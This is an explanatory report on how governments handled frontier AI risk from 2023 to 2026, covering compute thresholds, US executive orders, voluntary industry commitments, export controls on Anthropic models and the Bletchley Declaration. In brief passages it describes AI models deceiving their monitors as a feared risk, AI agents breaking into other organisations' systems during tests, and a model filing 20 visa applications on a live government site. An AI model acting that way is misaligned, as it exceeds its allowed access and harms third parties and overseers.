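# How governments responded to frontier AI risk before they regulated AI agents

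## What did governments mean by frontier AI risk, and what could they do about it?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 governments in North America, Europe and Asia began to treat these models as a possible source of catastrophic harm. They started with measures they could take quickly: joint declarations, promises from companies, executive orders and new testing institutes. The European Union and several US states later passed binding laws. Nearly all of these rules apply to models, and in 2026 regulators had to consider how well the rules fit AI agents, some of which had already caused incidents.

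The word "frontier" has never had one fixed meaning. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union applied it to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and to narrow systems that could cause harm. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper that shaped much of the early debate, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues limited the term to broad models that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because developers have to take precautions before anyone knows what a new model can do, and they conceded that their definition was too loose for a statute.

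The EU's AI Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many products, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*. Frontier models are the most capable models in this class. For these, the Act adds the term "systemic risk", which means harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale, as quoted in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

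An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Suppose an engineer wants to move a company's customer records to a new database. If the engineer asks a model for written instructions, they can read and reject them before anything happens. The engineer could instead use the same model as an agent by giving it a login, a command line and the goal of moving the records. It would then issue a command, receive the result and generate the next command in a loop, and it could delete the old records without anyone reading the command first.

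### How the subject reached governments

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. In an open letter published on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

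No government imposed a pause, but licensing received more serious consideration. On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In July Anderljung and colleagues proposed a regulatory system with a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were building, and some means of enforcement, with licences as one option. They argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so companies that the rules would cover helped to design them. The paper itself warns that regulators who depend on industry for expertise may drift towards industry's positions, and that licences could concentrate power in the firms that hold them.

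### The harms governments had in mind

The Bletchley signatories worried about deliberate misuse and about losing control of AI systems, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Legislators later made the list of risks more specific. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine frontier AI frameworks up to June 2026. All the US state bills in the comparison cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits with little human involvement. Most also cover loss of control, which first appeared in California's S.B. 53 in 2025. The bills define a catastrophe by the number of deaths (50 or 100) and the amount of damage ($1 billion). The EU's code of practice is broader and includes large-scale manipulation and threats to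 fundamental rights.

The fear about weapons is that a model could guide a malicious person without expertise through the design and synthesis of a pathogen or toxin. The fear about cyberattacks is automation, since software that finds flaws without human help can find a great many of them. The same ability helps defenders, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that it might help them more than attackers, provided they patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them. Loss of control, which can happen without a malicious user, means that a system acts outside the control of its developer or user, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor it.

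In 2023 most of these risks were still predictions. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that deployed models did not yet appear to have capabilities this dangerous. One of their most concrete examples was a narrow drug-discovery system that proposed over 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers used it to search for poisons. The evidence on cyberattacks has since become much stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. CSIS recounts that the White House, otherwise hostile to AI regulation, then briefly considered reviewing models before release.

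### Training compute as a proxy

A law meant to prevent harm has to specify in advance which models it covers. Capabilities would be the natural test, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, when someone may already have stolen or misused it. Legislators therefore turned to training compute, which developers can calculate beforehand.

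Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Chip makers rate the speed of their products in FLOP per second, so the total is easy to mistake for a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

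The case for using training compute as a regulatory threshold rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make fewer prediction errors when developers train them with more compute. Models that make fewer errors also tend to have broader abilities. Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate, that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets, and that a threshold spares small firms because compute tracks cost. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that training a model with 10^26 FLOP would cost around $100 million or more in compute alone.

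For a language model the standard approximation, which *UberWeb* (2026) applies to a range of published models, is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The six comes from counting. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training procedure works out the correction. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for those N is the part in use.

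In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, in which every parameter is active. That gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which matches Meta's own figure. It is the work of about 200,000 A100 chips running for a week at full rated speed. The result lies above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 of the US executive order of 2023, so the same model counts as a presumed systemic risk in Brussels and would have escaped the reporting duty in Washington.

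The precision of the estimate hardly matters here. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for model providers, accepts an error of 30 per cent, which would not move the Llama model across either threshold. It is harder to decide which computation to count. The Commission includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards, but excludes safety testing and failed experiments. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main training run because, they argued, later fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent. That was a reasonable simplification in early 2024, before developers began to use far more compute to train models to reason.

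The choice of exponent matters much more, because a tenfold difference in the threshold decided whether a rule covered a few models or most of the frontier. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers now publish little about how they train their models.

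The first of the proxy's two main weaknesses is that efficient models can fall below the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end of that range, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years; at the high end, it would do so in about seven months. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, can also produce a capable model below the threshold, because the Commission does not count the large model's compute against the small one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Anderljung and colleagues anticipated the problem and suggested a threshold that falls by formula,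 much as some dollar amounts in US law rise with inflation.

The other weakness is that the count leaves out whatever happens after training, including the tools a model is given. In the database example, the model that wrote instructions and the agent that deleted the records have the same training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that much of an agent's capability comes from the tools, memory and control loop around the model, and finds that the EU threshold and the former US one both ignore it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can improve performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. A 5-fold gain would make the Llama model perform like one trained with 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, but its official compute figure would barely change.

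Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of capability and an even cruder measure of risk. They argue that a threshold should serve only as a first filter to determine who must notify a regulator and test a model. The test results would then determine what safeguards the model needs. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because testing can show that those models don't need further safeguards. It does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, which a regulator needs another way to cover, such as the EU's power to designate them individually.

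### What governments could do, from weakest to strongest

A declaration binds only governments, and the commitment is political, so a signatory that does nothing faces no penalty. At Bletchley, the signatories resolved to build "respective risk-based policies" and left each country to do so under its own laws.

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to a government. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which CSIS says 20 companies signed around the Seoul summit of May 2024. A company that breaks one loses some reputation. On a scorecard that CSIS cites, Anthropic got a B– for keeping its Seoul promises and the other leading developers got a C or worse, but none of them faced legal consequences.

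Testing agreements are narrower and more practical. On 2 November 2023, ten governments, the EU and ten companies backed collaboration on testing the next generation of models (UK government, 2023). Individual developers later made agreements with government institutes that give the institutes access to models before release. The company has to consent, and neither Britain nor the United States has a statute that lets the testers ban a model because of a bad result.

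An executive order binds the US government's own agencies, and the next president can cancel it. It can bind companies only where Congress has already given the president that power, so an order could not create the licensing that OpenAI had asked for. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that agencies would need new legislation before they could require approval of a model.

Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the code is backed by a law, the AI Act. Developers that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission then concentrates on checking that they keep to it. Those that don't sign must prove compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information. Developers can be fined for breaking the Act but not for leaving the code.

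A statute binds everyone within its scope, willing or not. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a recall, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A statute that required a licence would be the strictest kind, because it would make release illegal until the state agreed. None of the frameworks in the CSIS comparison requires one.

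The stronger instruments also took longer. Governments agreed on the Bletchley Declaration within a year of ChatGPT's release, but the European Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026.

### Main steps, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven US companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires reports on the largest models |
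| November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration; Britain launches its AI Safety Institute |
| May 2024 | Leading developers sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes California's S.B. 1047 |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| February 2025 | The Paris summit drops "safety" from its title |
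| July 2025 | The EU publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI models |
| August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply |
| September 2025 | California enacts S.B. 53 |
| December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act; President Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws |
| January 2026 | South Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect |
| June 2026 | A US executive order sets up voluntary government access to models before release |
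| August 2026 | The European Commission gains the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models |

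## What did US presidents do without a new statute?

Without a new statute, a US president can ask AI companies for promises or use powers that Congress granted earlier for other purposes. President Biden first obtained promises from companies in July 2023, then added a reporting duty under a 1950 defence law three months later. President Trump revoked that duty in January 2025, then returned to the subject in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed his officials. His administration also relied mainly on promises, but in June 2026 it issued an export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers.

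### The White House commitments of 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. By 21 July officials had agreed on a text with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Little is public about the negotiations, so it is hard to say what the government asked for and didn't get.

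Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, trace how the list grew. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023. Apple followed in July 2024, after it had launched its own AI product, which brought the total to 16. The companies made eight promises:

1. To test models before release with internal and external red teams (people who attack a model to find dangerous behaviour), covering weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and harm to society.
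2. To share information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments and other companies.
3. To protect unreleased model weights, the trained numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model.
4. To reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities.
5. To develop watermarks or other ways of identifying AI-generated audio and images.
6. To publish what their models can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate.
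7. To research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. To build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and to support education about AI.

The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The July text applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it listed GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. It therefore covered no model on the market on the day of the ceremony. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, probably because a company such as Adobe might never build anything stronger than GPT-4, in which case the original wording would have committed it to nothing.

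### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted word for word from the White House text. The promise on model weights, for example, became three indicators, which cover whether a company has cybersecurity practices for weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. Scoring 16 companies required 480 yes-or-no decisions. They searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and left out leaks and press reports. They awarded a point only where they found enough evidence.

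The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The six highest scores went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Early signatories generally did better than late ones, but the companies that signed first were mostly large developers that already employed safety researchers, so the scores don't show that signing early improved any company's conduct.

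Model weight security was by far the weakest area, with an average score of 17 per cent, or 8 points out of a possible 48. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all 8 points, and the other 11 companies scored zero. This gap is worrying because a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Some of the zeros have innocent explanations, however. Several signatories hardly develop models, as Wang and colleagues point out, and Meta was then letting anyone download the weights of its main models.

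The scores depend entirely on public evidence, but only the sixth commitment included a promise to publish anything. A company may have excellent protection against theft and good reasons not to describe it. So 17 per cent is best read as a measure of disclosure, and actual security could be much better. Scores on other promises may be too generous. One indicator is whether the company "advances AI safety research", and any large laboratory can cite some work that qualifies.

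The study also could not establish whether the promises changed what the companies did. The White House had not arranged to monitor the promises or to tell the public about progress. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies making future commitments report after six months on what they did to meet each one. They also recommend more precise wording and different promises for companies that do different things.

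### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order covered civil rights, employment and the government's own use of AI, but its rules for frontier developers were all in section 4.2, which required companies to share some of the information they had already promised to share.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president require businesses to supply information about the industries that national defence depends on. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a model with a wide range of uses that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. A model counted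 even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent such uses.

The order also set a provisional compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The biological threshold is lower because biological models are far smaller than language models but may be more directly relevant to designing pathogens.

Developers had to report on three subjects:

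- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, including tests for help with biological weapons, for discovering and exploiting software flaws, and for self-replication

Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, equal to roughly 320,000 of the A100 chips described earlier, also had to report their location and total capacity. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model, in about eleven and a half days. The government would therefore hear about any single site that could train a reportable model that quickly. Because the reporting duty also covered planned training, a company could have to report before any of its models had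 reached the threshold.

The order gave the Commerce Department no power to license a model, delay its release or require a fix. If a developer had reported that its new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would have met its obligation and could have released the model the next day. The order was limited in this way because the part of the Defense Production Act that Biden used only lets the government gather information. The Act's penalty for wilful refusal, a $10,000 fine or up to a year in prison, was also modest for companies of this size.

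Reporting began on 29 January 2024, almost exactly at the 90-day mark (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Later that year the Commerce Department ran a pilot survey, and in September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had also proposed that US cloud companies identify foreign customers who train large models. Neither rule was final when Trump took office. The government did not publish the reports, so outsiders cannot judge whether they revealed a danger that officials would otherwise have missed.

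Agencies carried out other parts of the order faster. Standards officials wrote guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, the budget office set rules for federal agencies that use AI, and the new US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report after less than 15 months. Wang and colleagues note that the new administration did not undo the voluntary commitments of 2023.

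### From deregulation to Mythos

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated AI mainly as a race. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes a programme to speed up private innovation, build infrastructure and lead the world in AI policy and security. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the plan as a call to find and remove "onerous regulations". On security, the plan asked the Commerce Department's testing institute to work with developers to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks, and it told agencies to prepare for AI incidents, but neither request imposed a duty on companies.

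The administration became more active in April 2026, when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 partners because of the model's hacking abilities, under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's analysis of the issues for Congress. By 10 April the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had warned bank chiefs about the model, and by the end of the month the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let more organisations use it, according to press reports cited in a letter from the Office of Rep. Latta.

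In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House cyber office was working on a plan to require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state or local governments could use them. The companies were cooperating, partly hoping to avoid harsher measures. A draft framework went further and covered models before their public launch. Companies could share advanced models with agencies up to 90 days ahead, according to a report by The Information that Reuters' Srivastava relayed. Trump then pulled an early version of the executive order because of worries about American competitiveness, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

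### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the final version on 2 June 2026. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of departments 60 days to set up a two-part system of early access.

One measure is a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The other is a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model in progress qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and the two sides can choose those partners together. This is meant to let banks, utilities and other essential services repair their software before attackers get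 a comparable tool.

The official text of the order gives the government up to 30 days of access to a model before the date the developer plans to release it to trusted partners. A developer that offers two days of access is therefore still within the framework. Summaries often say that the 30 days come before public release or deployment, but no clause sets a minimum interval between the release to trusted partners and a public launch.

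The two presidents' orders differ in almost every respect:

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | More than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 with mainly biological data | Advanced cyber capabilities above a classified threshold |
| Who applies the test | The developer, from its own compute figures | The director of the NSA |
| What the developer provides | Training plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
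| Legal force | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Trump's test for coverage is the better of the two in one way, because it measures what a model can do and so can catch a capable model that took little compute to train. But it covers only cyber capabilities, so being able to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model. Developers also cannot work out for themselves whether their models are covered, and nobody outside the government can check whether the NSA has set a sensible threshold.

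The order bars reading its frontier-model section as authority for mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of models. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said officials had tried to keep the order from becoming regulatory, CyberScoop reported. The order's only coercive provision directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers.

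Officials carried out the cybersecurity part of the order fairly quickly. The order called for a clearinghouse within 30 days, where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in mid-July that the group existed and included developers of open-source models.

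Progress on early access is harder to follow. The 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that companies were about to see a draft, and that the White House had not published how they would submit models or how the government would test them. On 9 September, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking Trump to release the framework and objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier models. The public could at least read what Biden's order required of companies, although the companies' answers stayed secret.

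### The export-control directive

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep two new models from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. The instruction in effect imposed a licence on both models, ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of models. It did not formally contradict that order, because the disclaimer applies only to the order's own section on frontier models. Export controls rest on a separate law, and US rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

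Anthropic could hardly check the nationality of everyone who used its products, and it disabled both models for all customers the same day (Kahn, Fortune, 2026). Its older models stayed available. The Associated Press called the controls the most significant US step so far to restrict access to advanced models (*Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of export-control powers of this kind.

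Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. An official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Without the government's technical evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether it responded promptly to a real danger or overreacted to a minor flaw.

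On 26 June the government let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter announcing the decision. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, to work with the government on the release of future ones, and to report malicious activity. These promises are similar to those Biden's officials had obtained in 2023, but Anthropic made them while its best products were offline.

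At the government's request, and without a directive, OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said that extensive testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". The request was formally voluntary, but it probably carried more weight than a similar one would have a year earlier, because it came in the same month as the action against Anthropic.

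Anthropic was already in another dispute with the administration, which makes the motive for the June directive harder to judge. The company had asked the Pentagon not to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. In the lawsuits that followed, which Harris and Cho track, a federal judge in California blocked Trump's order and one of the two designations within a month. On 27 August the judge permanently barred enforcement of that designation, finding that the Pentagon had violated the company's constitutional rights and failed to follow proper procedure. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, so the Pentagon can still remove Anthropic's products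 from its systems.

Cutting off government business put little financial pressure on a frontier developer. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million in total, while by May the company's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. The greater danger to Anthropic was losing private customers that also worked for the Pentagon, and some defence contractors did stop using its models.

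### The accord and the demand for incident reports

During the summer OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The administration's next measure was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of promises, which Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Four of the six companies were among the seven original signatories of the 2023 commitments, and Nvidia joined those two months later. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. An executive order issued the same day directed agencies to use the term wherever the law allows and to propose a definition within 60 days.

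The companies accepted four layers of control, whose wording The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and that ensure it does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
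- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes the same check
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord's text says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

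The promise about hacking is new and addresses what agents had done that summer. Outside auditors are also an advance on the 2023 text, under which external red teams tested models but nobody checked the company's controls. But the accord makes little progress on the problem that Wang and colleagues thought most serious. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes publication. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They said only that they would meet to work out standards. An outsider who wants to score the companies on these promises in 2028 will face the same shortage of evidence.

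Ten days later the administration's tone changed. On 9 October Anthropic told the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had just created, about incidents it had discovered in late September. In one, one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website between May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. In a statement the same day, the task force demanded that all AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm and cooperate with law enforcement, and said the process was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the statement in full.

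Officials called this a mandate, but the statement cites no statute and gives no penalty. It also does not define an incident or specify how soon "immediately" is. It refers to a "memorandum of understanding" with the companies, presumably the accord, but none of the accord's four layers requires them to report anything to the government. Curi and colleagues also noted that the task force had not explained how it would enforce the demand. A company that ignored the demand would not have broken any rule identified in the statement, but it would have risked the administration's anger, which Anthropic's experience in June had shown could do real harm.

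Most of what followed was voluntary. The task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for reporting incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The following day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training of advanced models. The Justice Department set up its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the founding memorandum, which emphasises misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters and also calls for advice on legislation "without burdensome regulation".

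By 12 November the administration had moved from threats to incentives. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that Michael was still working on national standards for incident reports, and that officials had discussed how critical infrastructure companies could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News relayed Bloomberg's account of the same meeting in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, perhaps longer, to encourage AI companies to report them.

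One sensible argument for this is that a company that expects a lawsuit will investigate less and write less down. Aviation regulators have long offered some protection to pilots who report their own mistakes. But aviation also requires reports of serious accidents, and AI companies had no equivalent federal requirement. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that on 30 November, more than seven weeks after the demand, companies still decided how, when and what to report.

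### Speed, secret information and staying power

Presidents act alone partly because it is faster, and the record supports this to some extent. Biden's officials were collecting reports three months after he signed his order, while the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year after its AI Act entered into force. The export-control directive took effect within hours. No legislature could have acted that quickly, and a few hours may have mattered if the flaw in Fable 5 was as dangerous as officials feared.

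Officials moved slowly whenever they had to create lasting rules or procedures. The Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose a permanent reporting rule and never finished it. The framework for early access was still secret more than a month after its deadline, and the process for reporting incidents was still being designed at the end of November. Detailed rules take time, whether the authority comes from Congress or the president, because officials have to define the terms and consult the companies.

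The other argument is that the executive knows things the public and Congress do not. Intelligence agencies can test a model against classified attack methods, and companies may tell the government in confidence what they would never publish. Only the executive can do the NSA's benchmarking, for example. But officials did not always protect that advantage. On 24 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency could no longer use one of the most capable cyber models.

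Secret information also did little to expose the incidents of 2026. Anthropic told the State Department about the false visa applications months after the first had reached the department's website. CNA writes that AI companies often disclosed such episodes weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A government that relies on confidential cooperation learns only what companies know and choose to share. It needs another method, such as inspections or a legal duty to keep and hand over records, to find out the rest.

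Critics of executive action usually begin by objecting that a successor can easily undo it. Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 before its main rule was final. Trump's own measures have also been unstable. His administration lifted its export controls after 18 days and went from warnings to offers of legal protection in five weeks. Reversibility has some value when a government acts on thin evidence, since a mistaken statute could have kept Fable 5 offline for years. But it makes it harder for a company to decide whether to pay for a reporting team or an outside auditor, because the company cannot know whether next year's officials will still want one.

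Enforcement was weak for most of these measures. The commitments, Executive Order 14409, the accord and the October demand had no stated penalty, and the 2023 reporting duty had a small one. The export controls, by contrast, worked because Congress had already given the Commerce Department real power over exports. That power concerns who receives a technology, so officials could use it to keep Fable 5 from foreigners but could not have used it to stop a test model inside Anthropic from filling in forms on a State Department website.

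## What did governments agree internationally, from Bletchley onwards?

Governments also tried to deal with frontier AI together. From November 2023 they issued summit declarations, a G7 code of conduct for developers and a regular scientific report, and they collected safety promises from companies in several countries. The United Nations created its own scientific panel in 2025, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a line for warnings about AI incidents. None of these agreements is binding law. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and has no rules specific to frontier models.

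### The Bletchley Declaration

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The 28 countries that agreed the Bletchley Declaration included both the United States and China, only two weeks after the United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China. Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were also among the 28, but Russia was not. New Zealand joined a year later.

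The strongest sentence in the declaration is about the most capable models: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories were more guarded about loss of control, writing of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue something its developers and users did not want. They said they took this seriously because what these models can do is not fully understood and is therefore hard to predict. They did not mention human extinction, although the heads of three leading laboratories had done so five months earlier.

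The Bletchley Declaration leaves almost every decision to individual countries, so a government could claim to follow it whether it licensed every model or passed no law at all. Signatories agreed that they should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, and that each might classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The text sets no limit on the risk a country may allow, and its only dated commitment is to meet again in 2024.

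At Bletchley, governments that agreed on little else settled on a shared description of the problem and a process for returning to it. Fewer countries took part in more practical cooperation. On the summit's second day, ten governments, not including China, backed joint testing. The same ten and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

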